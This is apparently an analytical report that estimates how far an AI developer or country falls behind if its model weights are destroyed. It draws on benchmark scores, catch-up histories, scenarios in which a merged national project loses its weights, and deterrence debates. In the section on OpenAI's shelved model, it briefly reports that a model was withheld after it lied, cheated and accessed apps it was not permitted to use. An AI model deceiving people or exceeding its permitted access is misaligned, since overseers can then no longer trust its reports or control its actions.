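| It speeds up to the leader's old pace | 18 | +0.5 | −4 | −13 | 11 |
| It keeps its pace | 14 | +1.5 | −2 | −9 | 9 |
| It loses one month changing teachers | 11.7 | +2.7 | −0.8 | −7.8 | 7.8 |
| It loses three months because no better model is available | 7 | +5 | +1.5 | −5.5 | 5.5 |

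For another leading US company, the best single estimate is that it keeps its normal pace. If that estimate is wrong, it is probably too low, because the company had little to copy from the leader and would be attracting staff and customers. For Chinese and open-weight developers, a setback of zero to one month is reasonable while several US companies have strong models that followers can still access. A three-month setback is reasonable if the leader was alone at the top or if companies generally restrict access after an attack. Even with a three-month setback, a twelve-month rebuild leaves the leader behind in this example unless it retains progress or the follower can advance only by copying.

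An analyst can check some of this before any loss occurs. The score of the best surviving closed model matters most, because a follower well below it can still learn from it. A follower that does much worse on private tests and long tasks than on public benchmarks probably depends more on copying its teachers.

After a loss, the followers' releases are the most direct evidence of their speed, but the first one may mislead because a model released within about three months was probably already in training. The second release is better evidence of whether a follower has slowed. If that model falls short of the follower's earlier trend on private tests, a lower f is justified. If several of the leader's pre-training staff join the same follower, the analyst should raise f for that company and lengthen the rebuild delay.

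## Redo the estimate for a country instead of a company

When one company loses its weights, its country still has the models of its other companies. The country's lead is the gap between its best surviving model and the best foreign one. That gap can shrink only slightly even when the company falls from first place to third or lower.

### One leading company loses its weights

The US companies followed one another closely in their releases of late 2026. The scores below are from version 5 of the Intelligence Index, which Artificial Analysis (2026) launched on October 27. Tests with private questions or answers make up 60% of its weight.

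| Date | Model | Company | Score in November |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 28 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 60 |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 65 |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 62 |
| November 18 | Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 61 |

If Anthropic had lost all its best models on November 18, it would have dropped behind OpenAI and Google that day. The best downloadable model in late October scored 32, so if Anthropic had switched to that model, it would have been far below third place until it finished rebuilding.

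The United States would still have had GPT-6.2 Astra, 3 points below Fable 5.2. It first reached that level nine days earlier, when Fable 5.2 came out, so the backward-looking loss is nine days. The forward-looking loss is longer. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5 points more than GPT-6 Astra, which was out by the end of September. OpenAI therefore took at least seven weeks to gain 5 points, and at that rate would need at least four more weeks to gain the remaining 3.

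The estimate is similar on the ECI. Fable 5.2 led GPT-6 Astra by 8 points on the Artificial Analysis index and by 5 on the ECI. If the ratio between the two gaps is the same for GPT-6.2 Astra, it is about 2 ECI points behind Fable 5.2, or seven weeks of progress at 14 points a year. The conversion is rough because the two indexes combine different tests.

For any rebuild delay D, the country's loss is the smaller of two amounts:

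- the company's own lost lead, p × D − u
- the gap between the lost model and the best surviving domestic model, plus (p − r) × D, where r is the surviving company's pace

The country loses at most as much of its lead as the company does, because the rebuilt model counts toward the country's lead again as soon as it is ready. Suppose two companies each gain 14 points a year, and one loses its weights and makes no progress during a six-month rebuild. That company loses 7 points and the country loses 2. If the company would normally have gained 18 points a year instead, the losses are 9 and 4. Equal rates seem the better assumption for late 2026, given how quickly first place changed hands.

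After six months, OpenAI would be at about 179 on the ECI and Anthropic would return at 174. If Anthropic retained 2 points of progress, it would still be 3 points behind OpenAI, and probably behind Google too.

The country's loss also depends on which test is used to measure it. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on SemiAnalysis's own test of professional work in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, although they thought it weak at software engineering. Losing Fable 5.2 would therefore not lower the country's best overall score on that test.

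The timing of the loss matters more. Google had only just returned to the front with its September 30 model, which Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) describes as the company's first above its smaller Flash class in more than seven months. In late February, when only Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview, losing its weights would have set the US back nearly four months, unless another US company privately had an equally strong model.

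### Every leading company loses its weights

If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all lost their weights, the best remaining US models would come from companies such as Meta and xAI, which are not clearly ahead of the Chinese developers. On a test of long office tasks reported in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 1678, Meta's Muse Wonder 1659 and xAI's Grok 4.7 1638. The US lead would be close to zero until Anthropic, OpenAI or Google had rebuilt its weights.

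The next table shows the lead on the day the rebuild ends. The starting scores are 174 for Fable 5.2 and about 162 for Moonshot, its projected score for November. Every developer gains 14 points a year, and retained progress is zero.

| Rebuild delay | No loss | One US company loses its weights | All three do, and Chinese developers keep their pace | All three do, and Chinese developers lose three months |
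| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 12 | 10 | 8.5 | 12 |
| 6 months | 12 | 10 | 5 | 8.5 |
| 12 months | 12 | 10 | −2 | 1.5 |

The last column is more plausible here than it was for the loss of one company, because Chinese developers would have no leading US model to learn from. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides Chinese capabilities into homegrown ones, which come from domestic chips, researchers and data, and those derived from the United States. The second group includes smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage, returning researchers and the use of US models in research. Losing all three companies' weights would stop new distillation from their models and the use of those models in research, but it would do little to the rest.

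The last column of the table makes the three-month rebuild look better than it is. The United States regains its full lead, but for three months it has no model clearly better than China's.

### A merged national project loses its weights

A country could combine its leading companies into one project, with all their researchers and chips. Losing that project's weights would then do as much damage as three separate losses do now. With the figures above, the country would lose 7 points instead of 2 during a six-month rebuild.

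Merging could still be worthwhile if the single project were much safer. If we ignore attacks that hit several companies at once, the merged project would have to be 3.5 times less likely to lose its weights than the leading company was before the merger. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) judged that security at the leading labs fell far short of what they need against attacks that a hostile state makes a priority, and that insiders were a large part of the problem. A government project could impose stricter rules, but it would start with the same staff and many of the same systems.

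The other argument for merging is faster progress. If pooling raised the pace by a quarter, to 17.5 points a year, the country would gain an extra 3.5 points a year. But it would lose 8.75 points during a six-month rebuild, 6.75 more than it loses when only one of several companies is hit. That difference would cancel almost two years of the extra gain. An offline copy of the weights would avoid most of the loss, and a merged project has more reason to keep one than any single company does.

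At the end of 2026, the US government was not planning to merge the country's AI developers. *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI 'national champions'* (Stan, 2026) reports that it intended to name more than two dozen companies as champions and help them sell abroad. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president, at the launch of the accord in September, praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. An attack could change that, since Delaney expects Washington to take a more active role if China sabotages US projects. The first loss of weights might therefore lead to a merger, which would make the next loss more damaging.

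CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes how China's science ministry took over work from 15 other state bodies in 2018 and got bogged down in administrative work. Beijing came to see this centralization as an overreach.

### The same loss in China

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading US companies with dozens of Chinese ones that make competitive models. Meituan, a food-delivery company, released LongCat 2.0 in June 2026 after training it entirely on Chinese chips. By the end of the month it was among the three most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Gul concludes that China has no single point of failure. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* quotes Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence, who said Moonshot's Kimi showed that the success of Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, "was not a one-off".

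For this estimate, the number of developers in a country matters less than the gap between its best model and its second best. In Epoch AI's September data, Kimi K3 was about 5 points above Z.ai's GLM-5.2. If China had lost Kimi K3 and fallen back on GLM-5.2, Z.ai would have needed about four months to close the gap at its pace of 16 points a year.

The gap looked larger in October. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 on the Artificial Analysis index, while the best models with published weights, from DeepSeek and Z.ai, scored 32. The two best US models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, were a point apart. This comparison may exaggerate China's weakness because it leaves out Chinese companies' closed models. In July, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) credited new models from Moonshot and Alibaba with shrinking the US lead from months to weeks. But Alibaba owns the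 newspaper that published the article, and CAISI's tests that summer put Z.ai's best model six months behind.

Publishing model weights protects China better than the size of its AI field does, because users keep copies. Only unpublished models are vulnerable, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was still unpublished on October 27. An attacker who destroyed its weights before the release could have set China back several months.

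### Who gains

After an attacker destroys the leading model's weights, its gap with the front is its distance from the best model that anyone else still has. If China destroyed Anthropic's weights, the US lead would fall from 12 points to 10. That drop is less than two months of progress, a small gain for risking a war. OpenAI would gain more, because it would move into first place and could win Anthropic's customers. Delaney lists China's confidence that it can follow closely as a reason for it not to attack.

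With a merged US project, the same attack would remove the whole 12-point lead until the rebuild was done. Merging therefore increases both a rival's gain from an attack and the country's loss.

Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage US projects, because Russia can't otherwise compete. But if Russia destroyed the weights of all three leading US companies, China would have the best models. Russia would be closer to the front but wouldn't have overtaken anyone, so the attack would make sense only if Russia's aim was to stop the United States from dominating.

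A country with enough chips to run the best open-weight model won't fall below that model's level. The level is uncertain. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* takes the figure in its title from a Mozilla report. On the October version of the Artificial Analysis index, the best open-weight model was 26 points behind the leader and below Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small model.

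China's published models can't put it ahead of the United States, because US companies can run them too. Any advantage would come from models China had not published. Delaney also notes that China might not be competitive even with the same models, because it has fewer chips. A US company could run many more copies of Kimi than a Chinese company could.

### Losing chips is worse than losing weights

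In 2026, an analyst built a quantitative model of how long attacks on AI computing power would delay the United States or China in reaching superintelligence. The model starts from a forecast of the world's chip supply and gives China 9% of it by the time of the attack. In the model, more computing power speeds up the discovery of better methods, which reduce the computing power a given AI model needs. The analyst then removed part of a country's chips and calculated how much later it reached the same capability.

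A single loss of 50% to 90% of existing chips made little difference, because each year's new chips outnumber those of the year before. Losing the factories that make future chips produced a peak delay almost ten times as long, but later attacks caused less delay because the country already had most of the chips it needed. Repeated losses did the most damage. Overall, the analyst estimates a delay of one to five years, and no attack in the last year before superintelligence delayed it by more than three years.

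These results assume that the country keeps paying for new data centers. The analyst acknowledges that private investors might not. The delay would then be longer unless the government paid.

Rebuilding lost weights takes 3 to 12 months in the cases used here, which is mostly shorter than these delays, because a developer that still has its chips can train new weights. Weights can't replace missing chips, and losing chips also slows every later model. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that ten times as much computing power is worth one to two years. A country that permanently lost 90% of its chips would lose about that much time, although the 2026 model suggests that a growing supply would replace them.

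The analyst also tested what happens if a government gives nine-tenths of the surviving chips to the leading company for research. That nearly canceled the delay from losing both chips and factories. In the milder cases, the leading company could end up with more computing power than it would have had without an attack.

Pooling would work differently after a loss of weights, because all the chips survive. If one company is hit, the country gains most by lending that company's idle chips to a rival. Suppose the three companies have equal computing power and Anthropic's chips go to OpenAI. By the earlier formula for research speed, OpenAI's research would run 37% faster. This would add about 2.6 points in six months, slightly more than the 2 points the country lost. The country would benefit only after OpenAI finished a new training run, and Anthropic would have to postpone its own rebuild.

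If all three companies lose their weights, they would do better to pool their chips for one shared rebuild. Suppose a six-month rebuild consists of four months of training, which more chips can shorten, and two months of testing and security work. Three times as many chips would cut the training to 1.3 months at best, and the whole rebuild to 3.3 months. The US lead at the end of the rebuild would then be 8 points instead of 5.

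### Would rivals share their models?

Under the earlier guesses for research speed, Anthropic would retain about 0.7 points more in six months if its researchers used OpenAI's best model during the rebuild instead of an open-weight model. Anthropic would still be behind OpenAI after the rebuild, so the country's lead would not change, and Washington would have little reason to force OpenAI to share.

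OpenAI could sell Anthropic the same access it sells to anyone else. If it handed over the weights instead, Anthropic could serve its own customers on its own chips. But OpenAI's most valuable asset would then be on systems that an attacker had just broken into and might still control. OpenAI would also give up customers who were about to switch to it, and antitrust lawyers might object to an agreement between two of the largest sellers in the market.

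The most likely bargain is that Anthropic lets OpenAI use its chips in return for access to OpenAI's model. Anthropic would have idle chips and customers to serve, while OpenAI would have a working model and probably too few chips to meet the sudden demand. OpenAI could keep control of its model while running it on Anthropic's chips, and Anthropic could resell the service. OpenAI might be more willing to help if it feared being the next target.

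The companies could agree on terms before any weights were destroyed. Without an agreement, Anthropic would have to negotiate while its customers were leaving. The government has not prepared its own response. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls the lack of a strategy to deter weight theft and attacks on AI infrastructure a significant gap in US policy.

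## Check the estimate against developers that fell behind

The closest real cases for testing the formula are companies that fell behind for other reasons, or started with nothing, and then tried to catch up with the leading developers. Release dates can also be used to check how quickly rivals overtake a leader that stops improving its models.

The September 1, 2026 edition of Epoch AI's ECI data covers these companies, but not the newest models. Each gap below is the distance to the best model any company had released by that day.

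### Meta

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, whose stronger model, Maverick, scored 133.0. DeepSeek-V3 had reached the same score three months earlier. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model at the time, was 11.6 points ahead. Less than nine months before, Meta's Llama 3.1 had been 1 point behind the best model. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta also faced claims that it had trained on test questions, and that a former Meta AI executive denied them.

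Later in 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. It made Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, its first chief AI officer and hired heavily for a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. The unit released its first model, Muse Spark, on April 8, 2026, nine months after it was formed. *Life After Llama* reports that this was Meta's first model in a year. Muse Spark came fourth on the Artificial Analysis index and led some health and image tests, but it was weak at coding and agentic work.

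Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that the team rebuilt its pre-training system over nine months, changing the model's architecture, the optimization method and the choice of data. It also used a new system for reinforcement learning. Another article in Fortune (2026) reported that Meta had rebuilt its "AI stack from the ground up", but Meta still had its data centers and its Llama weights. Meta was replacing its training recipe, whereas the leader in this scenario still has its recipe and needs to rebuild its models.

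Meta compared the two recipes by training a series of small models and calculating how much computation each recipe needed to reach a given level of performance. The new recipe needed less than a tenth as much as Maverick's. Epoch AI estimates that better methods normally cut the computation needed threefold a year. At that rate, a tenfold reduction would take about two years. Meta achieved it in nine months, probably because other companies had already shown which methods worked.

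Muse Spark scored 152.6, 6 points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro. The day before, Meta's best released model had been 25.5 points behind. Epoch AI's May edition showed a smaller gap, with Muse Spark at 155.1 and GPT-5.4 Pro at 157.7. At 14 points a year, the gap went from about two months in the May edition to about five months in the other.

After that return, Meta stopped closing the gap. Muse Spark 1.2, released in August, scored 155.2, 7.3 points behind Claude Fable 5. Meta's newer models do well on some tests. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a test of tax work, Muse Wonder 1.0 passed 6% of attempts, compared with 4.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 10.8% for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

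Meta's year is good evidence that a rich company can change its methods and train a competitive model in about nine months. A leader with Meta's money that already has a working recipe should need less time. Meta's year doesn't tell us much about regaining first place, because Meta has not regained it.

### xAI and Thinking Machines

Elon Musk's company xAI started in 2023 with no model, though its founders included experienced researchers from OpenAI and Google. Its first model in the ECI data is the December 2024 version of Grok-2, which was 5.9 points behind the best model. In July 2025, two years after the company's launch, Grok 4 scored 146.9 and was 0.6 points behind.

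xAI did this largely with computing power. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 3 took about 12 times as much computation as training Grok-2. It was also about 100 times as much as DeepSeek used for R1, which scored slightly higher. By a more speculative estimate, Grok 4 used over seven times as much as GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored 3 points more. Epoch AI thinks both Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size.

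xAI didn't stay near the front. Grok 4.5 was 8.6 points behind in July 2026, and Grok 4.6 was 6.3 behind a month later.

Thinking Machines, the startup that lost several researchers in January 2026, had far less money. Its first scored models came out in July 2026, and the better one, Inkling-Small, reached 150.2. That was 12.3 points behind the front, or about nine months by the backward-looking measure.

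Both companies had to work out a training recipe as well as train a model, so two years is far too long an estimate for a leader that keeps its recipe and staff. But xAI had investors funding its growth and no customers to lose, and a leader might lack these advantages after an attack.

### Google

Google had a very large language model, PaLM, in April 2022, seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but Google still fell behind. OpenAI used about eight times as much computation to train GPT-4 as Google had used for PaLM. PaLM 2 was 11.5 points behind GPT-4 when Google released it in May 2023, and Gemini 1.0 Pro was still 9.3 points behind in December.

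Google passed GPT-4's score with Gemini 1.5 Pro in May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4 came out. Gemini 2.5 Pro then took first place on March 31, 2025, 28 months after ChatGPT came out, and held it for 16 days. Google led again for 23 days that autumn with Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch AI has no estimate of how much computation went into these models.

The first part of this recovery would be harder now. Google gained 12.5 points on the index in the year between PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which nearly closed the gap because the top score rose by less than 3 points. Epoch AI notes that GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year, longer than any model since. If the top score had risen by 14 points, as it now does each year, the same progress would have left Google slightly further behind.

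Of these companies, Google kept the assets most like those of the leader in this scenario: its own chips, a large research staff and a profitable business. It also shows how quickly such a company can catch up when it has a large model ready. On the Artificial Analysis index, its best model was 5.4 points behind Fable 5 in mid-August 2026, and Google was first by the end of October.

### OpenAI's shelved model

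OpenAI had a much shorter delay in autumn 2026. It launched GPT-6 Astra in early September and planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people expected a major improvement, especially at working without human help. On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

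OpenAI kept releasing smaller models in the meantime, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. According to OpenAI, the new model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*).

The flagship was therefore between two and a half and seven weeks late, depending on when in October it would otherwise have come out. At 14 ECI points a year, that delay amounts to a loss of 0.7 to 1.8 points. OpenAI shared first place on the ECI in late October. After Anthropic released Fable 5.2, OpenAI was third on the Artificial Analysis index for eight days, until GPT-6.2 Astra moved it to second. Anthropic's jump caused most of the change in order, and the delay made little difference.

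The scores may overstate OpenAI's recovery. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that early testers complained of unproductive loops, tasks that ended too soon and confusing answers. OpenAI replied that some of them had missed last-minute improvements.

This is weak evidence about a rebuild because OpenAI still had the weights of GPT-6.1 Astra and could continue training them, use them as a teacher or learn from what went wrong. Customers also had GPT-6 Astra throughout. A leader whose weights were destroyed would have none of these advantages, so seven weeks is a poor estimate of its rebuild delay.

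### Developers that did not return

Recoveries are easier to find than failures, because a company that gives up stops releasing models. In July 2023 Stability AI's Stable Beluga 2, built on Meta's Llama 2, scored 116.8, which was 9.4 points behind GPT-4 but 2 points ahead of Google's PaLM 2. In November the Chinese company 01.AI reached 117.0 with Yi-34B, about the same as the Gemini 1.0 Pro that Google released a month later. At the end of 2023 the three companies looked equally far behind, but only Google later caught up.

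Stability AI has no later score in the index, and 01.AI has none after March 2024. They may have built better models that Epoch AI did not score, since it scores only models with at least four benchmark results. Epoch AI lists a later 01.AI model, Yi-Lightning, without a score.

Mistral, a French company, is a better-documented case because it never stopped developing models. In July 2024 Mistral Large 2, trained with about as much computation as GPT-4, was 2.5 points behind the best model. In April 2026 Mistral Medium 3.5 was 19.2 points behind. By the backward-looking measure, the gap had grown from less than four months to more than sixteen. Mistral fell behind without any disaster, improving by about 9 points a year while the best models improved about twice as fast.

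Epoch AI argues that computing power matters most in determining which companies can compete at the frontier, and that efficiency probably can't make up for having a tenth as much. The cases fit that argument, since Google, Meta and xAI could all pay for very large amounts of computing. The leader in this scenario still has its chips, but if its investors left during a twelve-month rebuild, it could fall behind as Mistral did.

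| Developer | Start | Gap at the start | End | Gap at the end | Months between | Points gained per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | PaLM 2, May 2023 | 11.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | First place | 22 | 16 |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick, April 2025 | 11.6 | Muse Spark, April 2026 | 6.0 | 12 | 19 |
| xAI | Grok-2, December 2024 | 5.9 | Grok 4, July 2025 | 0.6 | 7 | 28 |
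| Mistral | Mistral Large 2, July 2024 | 2.5 | Mistral Medium 3.5, April 2026 | 19.2 | 21 | 9 |

### How fast rivals overtook a model that stood still

The same data allow a more direct test of the formula. Sixteen models took first place on the ECI between February 2024 and April 2026. Suppose the company behind each one had lost all its weights on release day and returned three, six or twelve months later with the same model. Its lead would then be the model's score minus the best score any other company had reached by that time.

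The median lead over the best rival on release day was 2.4 points. The second column shows the formula's predictions for that gap, assuming a follower's pace of 14 points a year and no retained progress. The longer tests exclude the later models because the data end on September 1, 2026.

| Rebuild delay | Predicted lead | Median lead in the data | Range | Still ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
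| 3 months | −1.1 | −0.3 | −6.6 to +3.1 | 8 of 16 |
| 6 months | −4.6 | −5.3 | −12.7 to +0.1 | 1 of 14 |
| 12 months | −11.6 | −14.4 | −17.5 to −8.9 | 0 of 10 |

The formula predicts well at three and six months, partly because Epoch AI fitted the pace of 14 points a year to many of the same models. The test is more informative about how much results vary. With a three-month rebuild, the leader had an even chance of returning in the lead, and the result could be several points better or worse than predicted.

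Another company passed each of the sixteen models after a median of three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* gives a much shorter median stay at the top, about seven weeks, but that figure also counts the times when a company replaced its own model. The releases of late 2026 suggested a gap of only one month between the leading US companies. The three-month figure is longer partly because it is measured from release day, when a leader is furthest ahead, while an attack could come at any time.

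OpenAI's o3 was the exception at six months, since no other company beat it for seven months. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both came within 0.2 points of it, so its lead was effectively gone much sooner.

Before 2024, a developer would have lost much less ground during a rebuild, because there were few strong followers and they moved slowly. If OpenAI had lost GPT-4 on the day it came out and needed a year to rebuild it, it would have returned 0.3 points behind Claude 3 Opus.

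Chinese developers took longer than US rivals to match the leading US model. Nine US models took first place from o1 to GPT-5.3 Codex, and a Chinese model matched each of them 3.8 to 9.4 months later, with a median of 7.1 months. The median is close to the forward-looking gap of six to seven months calculated earlier from Epoch AI's 8-point gap. In most of these cases, a six-month rebuild would have ended before a Chinese model passed the lost one, but a twelve-month rebuild would have ended too late in all of them.

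### Where the formula is too kind

The formula underestimates the loss from a long rebuild if a new method appears during it. In four of the ten twelve-month tests, the leader would have been rebuilding during the last months of 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models and was about to improve on them. Those leaders would have finished 16 to 17.5 points behind. The leaders in the other six tests would have finished a median of 11.4 points behind, almost exactly what the formula predicts. An analyst who expects another change of that size during the rebuild should add about 5 points to the estimated loss.

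The formula also overestimates how long a large lead lasts. The reasoning models o1-mini and o1 were 6.6 and 7.5 points ahead of the best rival on release day. The formula predicts that OpenAI could have spent six months rebuilding after either release and come back roughly level. In the data, it would have been 5.2 points behind after o1-mini and 3.2 points behind after o1. Both leads came from a new method that rivals copied within months, so they improved much faster than 14 points a year.

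Something similar happened in November 2026. The formula predicted that OpenAI would need more than four months to close the 5-point gap that Fable 5.2 had opened, but GPT-6.2 Astra closed about 3 of those points in eight days. OpenAI must have trained the model before Fable 5.2 came out, so it was not as far behind as its public score suggested.

### Where it is too harsh

A leader probably wouldn't spend twelve months reproducing a model that others had passed after six. It would do what Meta did and adopt whatever was working elsewhere. If a leader starts 1 point ahead of a rival that gains 14 points a year, the formula puts it 13 points behind after a year with no retained progress, or 7 points behind with the middle value of 6 points of retained progress. Meta was 6 points behind after its year, although it had started 11.6 behind. The middle value is therefore a better default than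 zero for a long rebuild, as long as the company keeps its funding and most of its staff.

Meta's nine months also make the twelve-month rebuild look pessimistic for a company with plenty of chips. Meta changed its architecture and its choice of data and built a new team in less time than the formula's worst case allows for replacing missing data and tools. However, a leader has a harder target because it must match its own lost model, while Meta could count as having returned without catching up with the leading developers.

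The evidence on how quickly the leader would catch up after the rebuild is mixed. The worked example assumed that the leader would then gain 4 points a year on its follower, so it would need more than two years to make up a 9-point deficit. If the follower gains 14 points a year, the leader would need more than four years at Google's average pace during its recovery, about 20 months at Meta's and about eight months at xAI's. Two years is therefore a reasonable middle estimate, but the range is very wide.

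None of these companies kept up its recovery pace for long. Meta gained only about 8 points a year in the four months after Muse Spark, and xAI about the same in the 13 months after Grok 4, while the front rose by 14. Part of the fast recovery came from methods that others had already found, and those run out as the gap closes. A forecast that extends beyond the end of the rebuild should use a fast pace only until the leader is within about 6 points of the front, because Meta and xAI each slowed at about that distance or fell back to it.

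## Judge whether the lost months matter

A leader that gains 18 points a year and retains no progress loses 9 points of lead in a six-month rebuild. That loss matters a great deal if a slightly better model lets a company or a state do something its rivals can't undo. Writers on AI deterrence disagree about whether it does.

### The case that a short lead decides little

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that any state will get far enough ahead to dominate the world with superintelligence. They point out that the gap between the United States and China is short, that China could very likely steal a US model if it wanted one, and that a nuclear power could probably protect enough of its arsenal to strike back at whoever led in AI. If they are right, a six-month lead adds little to a state's security, so losing it would matter little.

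Delaney lists China's confidence that it can follow closely as a reason for it not to attack. That confidence depends on progress being slow enough for China to keep up, or on China being able to steal weights until late in the process. Delaney doesn't assume either condition will hold, and estimates a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power to a lone US superintelligence. Delaney also estimates a 60% chance that China would then attack, and a further 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplied together, these give about a 25% chance that this kind of confrontation slows AI development by six months or more.

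In *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis argues that sabotage would probably slow an AI project without stopping it. In his view, a state that expects permanent dominance if it wins, or destruction if it loses, won't leave the race to avoid a delay. In the tabletop exercises he describes, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's projects, and both carried on at a slower pace.

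Abecassis assumes that a developer can go back to its last good copy after an attack. Losing every copy is worse than the cases he considers, but it is still a delay of 3 to 12 months. He also allows that cautious leaders might hold back if they thought a huge investment would probably fail. His argument is about deterrence, and it doesn't show that the lost months don't matter, because a delay too short to deter a state that hopes to dominate the world can still change who finishes first.

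### The case that a short lead can grow

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to Wildeford and Delaney in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They don't dispute that the United States and China are probably only months apart, but they argue that those months would matter much more once a developer began an intelligence recursion, meaning fully automated AI research in which AI systems build their successors. The first country to do this could expand its research enough to reach superintelligence while its rivals were still using human researchers.

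Hendrycks and Khoja quote Amodei's remark that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" and Sam Altman's suggestion that AI might do a decade of research in a year or a month. Both men run companies that raise money on such expectations, so the remarks are better evidence of what the companies plan than of what will happen. Hendrycks and Khoja's more modest argument, that a state can't base its security on the hope that the companies are wrong, is harder to dismiss.

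According to Hendrycks and Khoja, most projections put the time from the start of a recursion to superintelligence at months to years, while Abecassis thinks it could be days or weeks. A developer that lost its weights early in a two-year recursion could rebuild them and rejoin the race, but even the shortest rebuild would take longer than a three-week recursion.

No recursion has happened yet, so the evidence is indirect. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's staff, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. But METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most useful for AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure. At the end of 2026, models were doing part of the research, and nobody could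 reliably say how far they were from doing all of it.

### How acceleration changes the cost of a delay

The number of points a leader loses is its pace multiplied by the delay, so a six-month delay loses more points when progress is faster. Progress has already sped up once. Epoch AI fitted two joined straight lines to the 17 models that set ECI records between December 2021 and December 2025. The best fit changed slope in April 2024, from 8.3 points a year to 15.5. A six-month rebuild would have set the leader back about 4 points before the change and nearly 8 after it.

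The size of the change is less certain than its direction. The 90% range for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the range for the date is March 2023 to August 2024.

It is also unclear whether the pace is now steady or still rising. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve on four measures of ability. Progress had sped up on three of the measures. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, fit those three best, but several curves that keep getting steeper also fit well. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which a model gets five attempts and no tools, showed no acceleration. The three that did mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. Much of AI research is programming, but it also involves choosing what to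 work on, which is harder to check.

Progress in late 2026 looked faster than the trend. The best ECI score rose from 153 in mid-November 2025 to 174 a year later, a gain of 21 points, compared with a trend of 14 a year for reasoning models. Bogaart and colleagues point out that AI's contributions to research could speed up progress, but that Fable 5.2's score is only one data point. The two scores also come from different editions of the index, though the latest change in method moved scores by only about 1 point on average.

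The next table shows how much lead the leader loses during a rebuild at different paces if it retains no progress. Nobody has observed the last two paces. A pace of 90 is five times the leader's pace in the worked example and represents fast recursion, though well short of a decade of research in a year.

| Leader's pace, in points a year | Lost in 3 months | Lost in 6 months | Lost in 12 months |
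| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8.3 (before April 2024) | 2.1 | 4.2 | 8.3 |
| 15.5 (after April 2024) | 3.9 | 7.7 | 15.5 |
| 18 (worked example) | 4.5 | 9 | 18 |
| 36 | 9 | 18 | 36 |
| 90 | 22.5 | 45 | 90 |

METR's time horizon makes the points more concrete. It is the time a human expert needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon. GPT-4 and GPT-5 fit that rule. GPT-4 scored 126 and had a time horizon of about 5 minutes, while GPT-5 scored 150 and had a time horizon of a little over two hours. By this rule, a loss of 9 points makes the time horizon about three and a half times shorter, and a loss of 45 points makes it about 500 times shorter, although the second figure extrapolates far beyond the data behind the rule.

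The 45-point figure also assumes that training a model still takes six months when research runs five times faster, which may be wrong. A developer that gains 90 points a year must be producing better models every few weeks, either through short training runs or by continuing to train the same weights. If it uses short runs, the rebuild would be short too, and a developer that could rebuild in five weeks would lose about 9 points, the same as it would today. If it keeps training the same weights, it has to repeat all of that training, and the 45-point figure is closer to correct.

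An analyst would learn of an acceleration only after it had begun. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* reports that its method could reliably detect a twofold speed-up within two to three months in simulated data. If progress doubled in speed on the day the weights were lost, a three-month rebuild would be nearly over before an analyst could detect the change. Detection may take longer with real scores, since METR finds the relevant abilities harder to measure than before.

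### A loss just before or during a recursion

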